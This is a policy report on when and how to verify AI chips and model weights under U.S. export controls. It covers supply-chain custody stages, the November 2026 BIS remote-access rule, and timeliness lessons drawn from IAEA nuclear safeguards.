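# When to Verify AI Chips and Model Weights Under Export Controls

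## The path of a chip or a model from seller to user

Export controls require a seller to get a government's permission before certain goods may leave the country or reach certain buyers. The United States applies them to the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Governments grant permission largely on the basis of statements about what will happen to the goods, for instance that the chips will go to a particular data centre and stay there. Someone must then check whether those statements hold. No agency can watch every chip for its whole working life, so officials may have to choose a few points in a transfer at which to check.

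The controls have a military purpose. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the U.S. Commerce Department, says that its rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods with military uses, decides licence applications and investigates violations. The controls on AI chips date from October 2022, and Washington has revised them several times since. They still allow some sales to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the countries to which exports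 now also need a licence, with exceptions for some buyers: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe BIS as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the resource gap. BIS therefore has to choose where to check.

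### Who sells to whom

The company that buys a chip from its designer often doesn't run the chip itself. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, counts server makers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers. In the *Segment Information* part of its annual report for fiscal year 2026, NVIDIA estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan.

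Billing addresses are also a poor guide to where chips end up. Wccftech, a hardware news site, quotes an NVIDIA filing in which Singapore accounts for 22% of one quarter's revenue by billing location, although the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". A company can lawfully pay from Singapore for servers that go to Malaysia and serve customers in Japan, so a mismatch between billing address and destination is weak evidence of a violation.

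According to Avellar and Grunewald, some end customers buy directly from NVIDIA, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They sell through many smaller resellers around the world. This complicates planning checks, because the firms that are easiest to audit are the furthest from the user in the supply chain.

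The consignee is the party that receives a shipment, and the end user is the one that ultimately uses the item. The November rule pushes suppliers to look beyond the immediate buyer. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the need for a licence can depend on the data centre's own customers.

### One server, ten stages

In a hypothetical but ordinary example, a builder assembles a server with eight AI chips in California and sells it to a data centre outside Bangkok by way of Kuala Lumpur.

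At the *licence application* stage, the server may not exist yet. The exporter, here the builder, tells BIS what it will ship and to whom, and the end user signs a statement of what it will do with the machine. The resulting record covers names and quantities. The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a more detailed licence that identifies the chips themselves, their recipient and any intended transfers. If the machine has not been built, the exporter would have to supply the chips' serial numbers later.

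During *assembly*, the builder holds the chips, mounts them and records their serial numbers. Some chips also carry a secret key installed at the factory. Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that his company installs such a key so a customer can confirm a chip's origin without seeing the paper trail.

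The *export filing* comes before the goods leave. The builder or its freight forwarder enters the shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System and receives an Internal Transaction Number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and U.S. customs can read the entry. If the builder had assembled the server in Taiwan and shipped it straight to Thailand, there would be no entry, although U.S. rules could still apply to the sale.

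At *departure* a carrier takes over and issues an air waybill, or a bill of lading for sea freight, with the parties and the declared contents. The carrier has counted and weighed the crates but normally has not opened them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that once a chip has left port "there's really no way to locate it". That is fair for the chip itself. Carriers can follow the crate by its tracking number, but the number does not show whether the chip is still inside. The law can also change while a shipment is in transit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that shipments already en route when BIS published the November rule had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

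*Transhipment* is the passage of goods through one country on the way to another. The crate waits in a Kuala Lumpur warehouse, handled by people who may know neither the exporter nor the user. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports that Malaysia now requires a permit for high-performance U.S. chips even when they only pass through. At least one government record of this stop should therefore exist.

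The next step is *customs arrival* in Bangkok, where the importer or its broker declares the goods. Investigators can use such declarations long afterwards. C4ADS, a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, analyzed trade records with *The New York Times* and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. This method works only if someone described the goods truthfully, and a customs entry doesn't show which building the server went to next.

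At *delivery*, the consignee signs for the crate, and the quantities in the consignee's receiving report should match those on the shipping papers. If the consignee is a reseller, the end user does not have the machine yet.

During *installation*, the data-centre operator racks the server, powers it and connects it to a network. From then on, the chips can identify themselves to a remote computer. Avellar and Grunewald note that methods for locating chips over a network work only from this stage and would not detect a diversion in transit. According to them, general U.S. recordkeeping duties do not cover inventory logs, and BIS's figures total past shipments rather than list the chips now in the data centre. Without such a list, an inspector can still notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner bought, but can say little about any particular chip.

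During *use*, the operator keeps the server and rents out its computing power over the internet to customers who may be anywhere, so the user can change without the hardware moving. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the operator starts supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

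*Resale* returns the server to an earlier stage. A sale to a buyer in another foreign country is a reexport, and a sale within Thailand is an in-country transfer. U.S. rules can cover both, but the in-country sale may not cross a border, so it may leave no customs record. Avellar and Grunewald write that NVIDIA and the server builders aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. The foreign reseller remains liable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, a record of who has each chip, in which the latest recorded holder is responsible if the chip is diverted. This would give established firms a strong reason to be careful about their buyers, but it would be less of a deterrent to a shell company that its owners can abandon. This stage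 also includes retirement, because an owner can declare working chips dead and sell them quietly, so *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for verified decommissioning.

| Stage | Who holds the server | Who vouches for it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Nobody yet, or the builder | Exporter and end user | Application, licence, end-use statement |
| Assembly | Server builder | Builder; chip maker for any factory key | Purchase order, serial numbers |
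| Export filing | Builder or freight forwarder | Exporter or forwarder | Electronic filing and transaction number |
| Departure | Carrier | Carrier, for the crates | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data |
| Transhipment | Warehouse or forwarder | Warehouse or forwarder | Warehouse log, transit permit in some countries |
| Customs arrival | Carrier or customs warehouse | Importer or broker | Import declaration |
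| Delivery | Consignee | Consignee | Signed receipt, receiving report |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Operator; the chips, once online | Inventory list, signed device report |
| Use | Data-centre operator | Operator | Customer and usage records |
| Resale | New owner | Seller and buyer | Sales contract, any notice to the authorities |

### Attestation and verification

Nearly everything in the third column is someone's claim. An attestation is a statement that something is true at a given time, but the term has two uses that are easy to confuse. Lawyers use it for a certificate that a person signs, such as the end user's statement in the licence file, while engineers use it for a report that a device signs with a cryptographic key. Typically, a remote computer sends the chip a new random number, and the chip returns it with a signature that only its own key can produce. The signature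 identifies the chip to the remote computer.

The two kinds of attestation cover different facts and are available at different times. A person can say who owns a company and make promises about the future, and can go to prison for lying. A chip's signature is much harder to forge than a letterhead, but it carries no information about ownership or intentions. People can sign at any stage, and the statements that matter most to a licence come at the beginning. A chip can sign only when it has power and a connection, which in practice means from installation onward. Between departure and delivery, the only evidence is usually the papers of carriers, warehouses and customs brokers.

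Verification means obtaining evidence, independent of the party's own word, that an attestation is true. Avellar and Grunewald define it as obtaining information that settles "with a high degree of confidence" whether a violation has occurred. Independence matters more than the number of documents. An exporter's invoice that matches the same exporter's packing list adds very little evidence, but a match with the carrier's log adds some, because both companies would have to be wrong or dishonest. Avellar and Grunewald still rate document checks low in effectiveness because people forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

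### Custody gaps

A custody gap is an interval in which nobody accountable can show where the controlled item is or who holds it. In an invented example, an airline hands a crated server to a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur on 4 January 2027, and the warehouse logs it. The waybill for the onward flight is dated 13 January. In between, the warehouse released the crate to a trucking firm that kept no log, while the forwarder believed it was still on the shelf. A crate with the right weight and labels arrives in Bangkok on 14 January, but no one can account for the server during those nine days.

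Nothing may have happened in those nine days. A custody gap is an opportunity for diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that the authorities have not approved. Diversion can also happen without a gap, as when an operator who knows where every server is rents them to a forbidden customer. After a gap, the next check has to establish more. If the operator connects the server in February and the chips sign with the expected keys, the exporter knows that nobody swapped them. If the operator stores the crate as a spare, the doubt remains for as long as it stays in storage.

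To prevent gaps, companies used to send employees to watch a production run at the factory and follow the chips to their destination, accounting for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering. This was expensive and open to abuse. In 2020, Infineon looked at what it would take to build in location tracking, with final programming and testing in secure rooms at a subcontractor, and found that it would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. That increase ruled it out for cheap parts, but the same few dollars would be negligible in the price of an AI server, so the estimate is weak evidence of what owners of AI chips could afford.

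### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that, together with the code to run them, make up a working AI model. They are stored as a file, which takes up one terabyte for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that file in a little over two hours, less time than the crate in the example waited for a truck.

Weights can move faster than chips, but the more important difference is that they can be copied. When a builder ships a server, it no longer has that server, so an auditor can find that it is missing. Sending or stealing weights leaves the original in place, so an auditor cannot detect the transfer by counting what remains. There may also be no single latest holder, since ten parties can each have a complete copy. Officials who ask for the file back cannot be sure they have recovered it, because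 the recipient can return one copy and keep another.

Much of the table above also does not apply to model weights sent electronically, because there is no carrier, waybill or customs post. The remaining steps are that a sender transmits the file, a machine receives it, and an operator later loads the weights onto chips and runs them. Any record of these steps is held by the sender, the recipient or a network provider, and officials do not ordinarily see it. U.S. law once offered a starting point by requiring a licence for the weights of the most advanced models, under the classification ECCN 4E091. Holland & Knight report that the November rule removed this requirement along with the rest of the January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

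## What export rules require before departure, in transit and after arrival

U.S. export rules depend mostly on statements that companies make before a chip leaves the country. The exporter classifies the product, finds out who wants it and, where necessary, applies for a licence. Fewer obligations apply once the goods are abroad. The rule of 19 November 2026 moved part of the burden to the years after delivery, because a data-centre operator now sometimes needs permission when its customers change. Law firms' summaries of the rule describe new licences, records and reports, but no schedule of inspections.

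### Before anyone applies for a licence

A manufacturer may have to vouch for a chip before anyone installs it in a server. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre chips unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. According to the National Law Review, some foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and packaging firms can do this by attesting to the characteristics of the finished chip. The November rule narrows that option when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China or one of many other listed countries. The attestation is better evidence than most because the company giving it has the chip and can measure it. But it covers only what the chip can do, and the company may know little about where the chip will go.

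The exporter's duties depend on its "knowledge", which includes "reason to know", according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), so an exporter cannot protect itself simply by not asking. BIS publishes red flags, which are circumstances that oblige an exporter to ask more questions before it ships. One long-standing example is a buyer who names a freight forwarder as the final destination. A single rule added eight new red flags, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The exporter keeps the answers in its own files, and BIS may see them only if it investigates, perhaps long after the chips have shipped.

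BIS requires a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which includes China. This applies even if the chips are delivered elsewhere, so an exporter needs a licence to ship them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Germany. The exporter can look up the parent in a company register before shipping, but the subsidiary may have a different parent a year later.

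### H200-class chips for China

The most detailed list of statements applies to a group of chips that the United States allows into China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed license applications for them with a presumption of denial. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now decides case by case on chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200 or AMD's MI325X. The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing speed, below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

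The exporter must certify some facts about its own business. It reports how many of the chips it has shipped to U.S. customers, gives the chip's specifications, and explains any changes to them since launch. It must also show that sales to China will not delay U.S. orders or take up foundry capacity that U.S. customers need. The computing power that goes to China and Macau may not exceed half of what U.S. customers have received in the same product, counted from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If U.S. customers had received 400,000 chips by that date, up to 200,000 could go to China and Macau. These figures describe past events, and BIS can compare them with the exporter's sales records.

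The certifications about the buyer are harder to check. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military use or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It describes the site's physical security and reports how the consignee says it screens customers. It also lists any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

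If the consignee rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the consignee will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence does not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The rule lets the exporter do this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". In that case, the exporter gets only a second attestation from the same company about its future conduct.

The laboratory test is much closer to real verification. Before export, an independent laboratory must review every shipment and confirm that the chips do not exceed the stated processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others) and memory capacity. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and test the chips there. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and it earns only its fee. It can test a representative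 sample rather than every chip if it chooses the sample itself. The exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate before the goods leave.

These tests are a good way to check whether a chip is too powerful for the licence, but they give no evidence of where it will end up. BIS also set no limit on the time between the test and departure and did not require anyone to seal the tested goods, so someone could in principle swap the chips in a warehouse near the airport.

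BIS describes the certifications as part of the licence application, but it also accepts a commitment to submit them later, as long as they reach its online licensing system before export. Officials can therefore approve a licence before seeing the certifications. This is unavoidable for the laboratory certificate, since the exporter may not yet have the chips, but it is harder to justify for the description of the buyer's security.

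The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries, so a chip packaged in Taiwan has to enter the United States first to qualify. The extra stop adds time and freight charges, but it lets the laboratory test the chip and creates a U.S. export filing.

The rule is vague about checks after arrival. BIS writes that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It sets no date for these checks and does not commit to a visit. The rule also does not require the chips to report their location, a requirement that members of Congress proposed separately in the Chip Security Act.

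BIS estimates that a standard licence application takes 29.7 minutes, and it expects the new policy to add about 100 applications a year. The time estimate is an average for a form that exporters of all kinds use, and it is very unlikely to include the time needed to find out who rents computing power from a data centre in China.

### The export filing

The exporter's next formal statement is the electronic export filing, made just before departure. The Census Bureau's Foreign Trade Regulations have long set the deadline by mode of transport. The exporter or its agent must file 24 hours before loading at the U.S. port for sea freight, two hours before scheduled departure for air freight, two hours before the train reaches the border for rail freight, and one hour before the truck reaches the border for road freight.

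The server going from California to Bangkok in the earlier example would probably travel by air. In two hours, a computer can compare the consignee's name with a list of banned parties, or the quantity with a licence, but an official would hardly have time to call the data centre in Bangkok and find out whether it exists.

If the sale needed a licence, BIS already has the application, and the export filing mainly lets officials check that the shipment matches it. If no licence was needed, the filing may be the government's first notice of the sale. BIS estimates that the filing takes three minutes to complete. It lists the recipient and the quantity of goods but does not ordinarily include each chip's serial number, so an inspector cannot use it later to tell one server from another of the same model.

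### Transit through Malaysia and Singapore

After a shipment departs, U.S. rules depend largely on documents that travel with it. The EAR require the exporter to put a destination control statement on the commercial invoice, warning that the goods may go only to the named destination and user. A warehouse worker who reads the statement learns that the goods are sensitive, but it does not require a reply to the U.S. government.

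Malaysia gives its officials more notice. In July 2025, its trade ministry announced a permit requirement for high-performance U.S. AI chips. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before they export, tranship or carry the chips in transit, which would give officials time to contact the intended recipient and ask U.S. officials about the sale. The ministry relied on a catch-all provision in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on the country's control list.

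The permit depends on an honest description of the goods. It also covers only goods that are leaving or passing through, not chips that a company imports and keeps. Malaysia may soon collect some evidence about those chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Power data would be useful because it can contradict an import record. For example, a data centre that claims to run 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 2,000 would need to explain the discrepancy.

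Singapore's government, by contrast, maintains that it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it enforces multilateral ones and has warned companies not to use Singapore to evade foreign rules. A shipment could therefore break U.S. law without breaking Singapore's export law. An American exporter cannot assume that officials in Singapore have checked a shipment against U.S. rules just because it passed through without incident.

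EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the November rule. Singapore has reason to cooperate, because the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), commits the Commerce Department to monitoring countries that tolerate evasion. Consequences for those countries could include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the U.S. export control system.

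### Reports from validated data centres

For about two years, U.S. rules also offered a way to collect regular evidence after arrival. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve a foreign company in advance as a validated end user, so that suppliers can ship certain goods to it without applying for a licence each time. In October 2024, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended this status to data centres. A data centre with this status had to keep an inventory of its chips and report to BIS twice a year.

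An inventory can show that chips have left a data centre since delivery, which a shipping record cannot. If a data centre received 1,000 chips and 960 remain, the shipping record still shows 1,000. But with half-yearly reports, an operator could sell 40 chips the day after filing and not have to report again for almost six months. Even then, it might keep the missing chips on the list if it did not expect anyone to count them.

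The November rule abolished the data-centre scheme. The National Law Review notes that the rule left the general programme for validated end users in place. The duties that now apply to AI chips concern shipments and customers more than inventory. The amount of evidence BIS lost depends on how many data centres would have joined the scheme.

### Licences for five more countries

The new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within those countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that sending such chips to about 45 countries now requires a licence, up from about 40. BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. According to the National Law Review, the agency considers U.S. security interests, the strength of the country's own export controls and the country's cooperation with BIS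 on enforcement. A company in Thailand may therefore find it easier or harder to get a licence depending on the Thai government's export controls and its cooperation with BIS.

For most sales to these countries, the licence requirement lets BIS review the buyer before the chips leave. In the Bangkok example, the server builder could have shipped in October without a country-based licence. From 19 November it needs one, unless the final user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

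If the user qualifies for that exclusion, the supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report by the first business day of the following month. Katten's summary places this duty on the recipient, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and WilmerHale place it on the exporter or other supplier. The report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity, the TPP and the date. The National Law Review's list of the report's contents does not mention serial numbers.

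The monthly report cannot stop a shipment because it comes afterward, and it can be due more than a month later. If a supplier ships on 1 December 2026, its report is due 34 days later, on 4 January 2027, the first business day of the new year. The report for a 31 December shipment is due the same day, four days after the shipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still use the monthly report to decide where to send an inspector. *15 CFR Part 743*, the part of the EAR on special reports, offers a precedent because it already contains a section on post-shipment verification of high-performance computers. For chips that go straight from Taiwan to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, without a U.S. export filing, the monthly report may be the only regular record BIS receives.

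The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement. According to Legal 500, most transfers there need a licence, which BIS presumes it will approve, but no licence is needed if the consignee and every end user are on an approved list. Vetting those companies before any particular sale avoids a separate application for each shipment, but a company could change after BIS has listed it.

### Twelve million TPP

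The rule's other main control, new section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to data centres in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power to companies from the restricted countries.

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. NVIDIA's H100 performs roughly 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so its TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

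Twelve million TPP corresponds to about 758 H100s or H200s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. TechCrunch calculates about 750, a figure The Vanguard USA repeats. For chips just under the January rule's limit of 21,000 TPP, the number falls to a little over 570, and it will fall further as chips become faster. WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence.

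The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted-country companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s stays below it if those companies can use 500 of the chips, while a site with 800 exceeds it if they rent all 800. An inspector who counts servers would find the larger site more suspicious, although only the smaller one needs a licence under this section. To find out which site exceeds the threshold, the inspector needs customer contracts and records of who used which machines.

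BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the link is purely digital, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the capacity that serves restricted-country companies from the rest. Separation would also make verification easier, because an auditor could examine one group of machines instead of a worldwide network.

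The rule also covers access through intermediaries. If a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, its computing power can count. This sensibly prevents a Chinese company from renting through a cooperative firm in another country. But it also requires the supplier to know something about a company two steps beyond its direct customer, and each company in that chain may have good commercial reasons to keep its client list private.

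An exception covers computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes systems designed or used to generate new content. The same chips can usually run both kinds of system, so someone has to establish what software they ran over time, which a check on the day of installation would not show.

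### When the use changes after delivery

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) stresses that the supplier's knowledge matters "at the time of the transaction". In a hypothetical case, a supplier delivers 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Frankfurt on 10 December 2026. The operator has no customers from restricted countries and no plans to find any, so section 744.24 does not require a licence. In June 2027 the operator agrees to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese company. The supplier was right that the delivery needed no licence, but the operator now needs one, even though no hardware has moved.

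BIS treats such a change of use as an in-country transfer. The duty falls on whoever owns or operates the equipment, even if they took no part in the original import. WilmerHale adds that data centres run by American companies are not exempt. An American cloud provider in Malaysia may therefore avoid the country-based licence requirement but still need a licence because of its Chinese customers.

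Suppliers must tell recipients that a later change to a restricted use requires BIS authorisation. They must also obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Without the warning, a German or Thai operator may have no reason to think about U.S. law when it signs a local rental contract. Once warned, the operator can no longer claim ignorance, but BIS still relies on it to report a change in customers, and it may lose a large contract by doing so.

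Law firms disagree about what follows if a data centre will not answer the supplier's questions. The National Law Review and A&O Shearman describe the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The supplier might still be able to do so with evidence from elsewhere. WilmerHale, Katten and Holland & Knight read the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This stricter reading gives the supplier a strong reason to abandon the sale. On either reading, the supplier has the most bargaining power before delivery, when the data centre still wants the chips. After installation, the supplier may have to rely on a contract or on the operator's hope of buying more.

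### Existing arrangements

One of BIS's two transition periods gave shipments already under way 30 days, ending on 19 December 2026. It covered only goods that had previously qualified for a licence exception or needed no licence. A carrier's waybill can show that a crate left in time, and a signed receipt can show when it arrived. If the crate for Bangkok had left California on 17 November and stayed in a Kuala Lumpur warehouse until Christmas, it would have lost this protection before it left the warehouse.

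A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to restricted-country companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The operator cannot control when BIS decides, and Legal 500 notes that the rule does not explain what happens if the application is still pending then. BIS also does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the 12-million threshold to apply.

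The stated penalty is that the data centre may "face future export restrictions". This could deter an operator that needs new chips every year or two, but one that already has all the chips it wants has much less to lose.

### The dispute over remote access

BIS has not always claimed that it could control the renting of computing power. WilmerHale quote its earlier advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, an unenacted bill that would extend export controls to remote access. WilmerHale infer that BIS thought it needed the bill. But an agency may also support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it has, so BIS's support is suggestive but not conclusive.

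In the November rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that Chinese companies should not be able to rent what the law prevents them from buying. That is a good policy argument, but it does not establish that Congress gave BIS the power to impose the control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, so the dispute is about whether BIS is regulating an item or a service.

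BIS has the strongest case when a supplier ships new chips, because an item crosses a border and export rules have long taken its intended use into account. The case is harder to make when an existing data centre changes customers, because nothing moves. Yet the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so the item need not change hands. The new rule may even be compatible with the old advice, since the remote customer receives no controlled item but the use of the chip has changed.

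That reasoning does not apply to a data centre whose customers stayed the same before and after 19 November, because there is no new export and no change of use. WilmerHale observe that BIS does not say which existing prohibition the 90-day licence would release the operator from. The threat to restrict future exports avoids part of the problem, because BIS does not need authority over the rental service to refuse the next shipment of chips.

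BIS has also reinterpreted a rule that, since October 2023, has required suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" from the restricted countries. BIS now maintains that the rule always covered chips for a data centre where such an entity remotely used more than half the computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that broke the rule to disclose the violation voluntarily.

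National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises this as a retroactive ban, because it had apparently been lawful for companies to rent chips in countries where they could not buy them. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". A supplier that checked its buyer carefully in 2024 may have recorded every fact correctly and still, in BIS's view, have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the sale needed a licence.

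Federal agencies may not have been united behind the rule either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule. BIS must still decide licence applications and investigate violations.

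### Who attests and who can check

| Duty | Moment | Who attests | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of an advanced chip | After manufacture, before sale | Foundry or packaging firm | BIS |
| Customer checks and red flags | Before shipment | Customer to exporter | Exporter; BIS if it investigates |
| Certifications for H200-class exports to China | At application or, with a commitment, before export | Exporter, partly on the consignee's word | BIS |
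| Test of H200-class chips | In the United States, before export | Laboratory | Laboratory, usually from a sample |
| Electronic export filing | From 24 hours before loading by sea to one hour before a truck reaches the border | Exporter or agent | U.S. customs and BIS |
| Malaysian notice and permit | At least 30 days before export or transit | Company moving the chips | Malaysian authorities |
| Validated data-centre report, until November 2026 | Every six months | Data centre | BIS |
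| Report on U.S.-headquartered users in the five countries | First business day of the following month | Supplier | BIS |
| Licence after a change of use | Before the restricted use begins | Owner or operator | BIS |
| Licence for an existing data centre | By 17 February 2027 | Owner or operator | BIS |

BIS appears often in the last column because it has the authority to ask for evidence. The rules do not show how often it asks, or whether it visits the site or accepts the company's account without checking. Those answers would have to come from inspection and enforcement records.

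Export regulations can contain duties that BIS does not enforce. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. During that time, the legal text still included a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a control on model weights. Companies had to read the press releases as well, and Morrison Foerster write that even then it was unclear which parts still applied.

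## How long a check can wait before it comes too late

An inspector who counts 500 servers in a Bangkok data centre on 1 March learns where they were on 1 March. Every day after that, the count becomes a worse guide to where the servers are now, at a rate that depends on how fast someone could move them. A count from January is still useful in June if a diversion takes a year to carry out, but when servers can be diverted over a weekend, Friday's count may be wrong by Monday.

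### Conversion time

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 2022 glossary defines *conversion time* as the time needed to turn a material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. *Detection time* is the time available to detect a step towards a weapon. The agency uses it to plan how often to inspect, so that an inspector arrives before the diverter has finished.

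The agency's 2001 glossary gives the resulting deadlines, which it calls timeliness detection goals. The table lists them next to the conversion times from the 2022 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
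| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals mostly match the upper end of the conversion time. Metal is the exception, because a diverter could finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. The agency presumably accepted this because weekly inspections would be very expensive. It also allows longer deadlines in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

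The conversion times assume an opponent who has already built and tested the necessary facilities. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they also assume that the opponent has planned the diversion and chosen each step to keep the risk of discovery low. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

### How fast someone can divert a chip

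A chip needs no conversion, because a server that works in Bangkok will work in Shenzhen once someone has installed and connected it. Transport, which the IAEA leaves out of its conversion times, would therefore take up most of the time. The calculations below assume that a prepared smuggler needs 14 days. That figure is an illustrative guess, and a direct flight could make the time much shorter.

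By this standard, the monthly report to BIS can come almost three weeks too late, and the half-yearly inventories from validated data centres could have come more than five months too late.

Renting is even faster, because an operator can open an account for a forbidden customer in minutes. No schedule of visits can catch this in time, so the operator would need to verify customers before giving them access.

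A diverted server also differs from diverted nuclear material because it goes on producing computing power for years, so finding it late can still prevent most of the harm if the authorities can seize it. But U.S. officials can't seize a server in China, so their deadline may be the moment it leaves the last country whose government would stop the shipment, perhaps days before anyone switches the server on.

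The IAEA also sets a *significant quantity* for each material, roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes that much at once, from protracted diversion, in which they take small amounts over time. BIS has no direct equivalent for missing chips, but its limit on remote computing power, about 95 servers with eight H100s each, can serve as a rough comparison. A thief could take 95 servers in one night, or eight a month for a year. Someone checking the inventory each month might assume that eight missing servers were away for repair.

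### Servers waiting for a check

Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 servers a month and an inspector verifies each one six months after delivery. At any time, 6,000 unverified servers, containing 48,000 chips, are in use or in storage. This stock at risk is the number of servers delivered each month multiplied by the delay in months.

If the inspector comes after one month instead, only 1,000 servers are at risk. The inspector verifies 1,000 servers a month in both cases, so the faster schedule needs no more checks once the backlog of 5,000 is gone. It may still cost more, because an inspector who waits can cover several deliveries in one trip.

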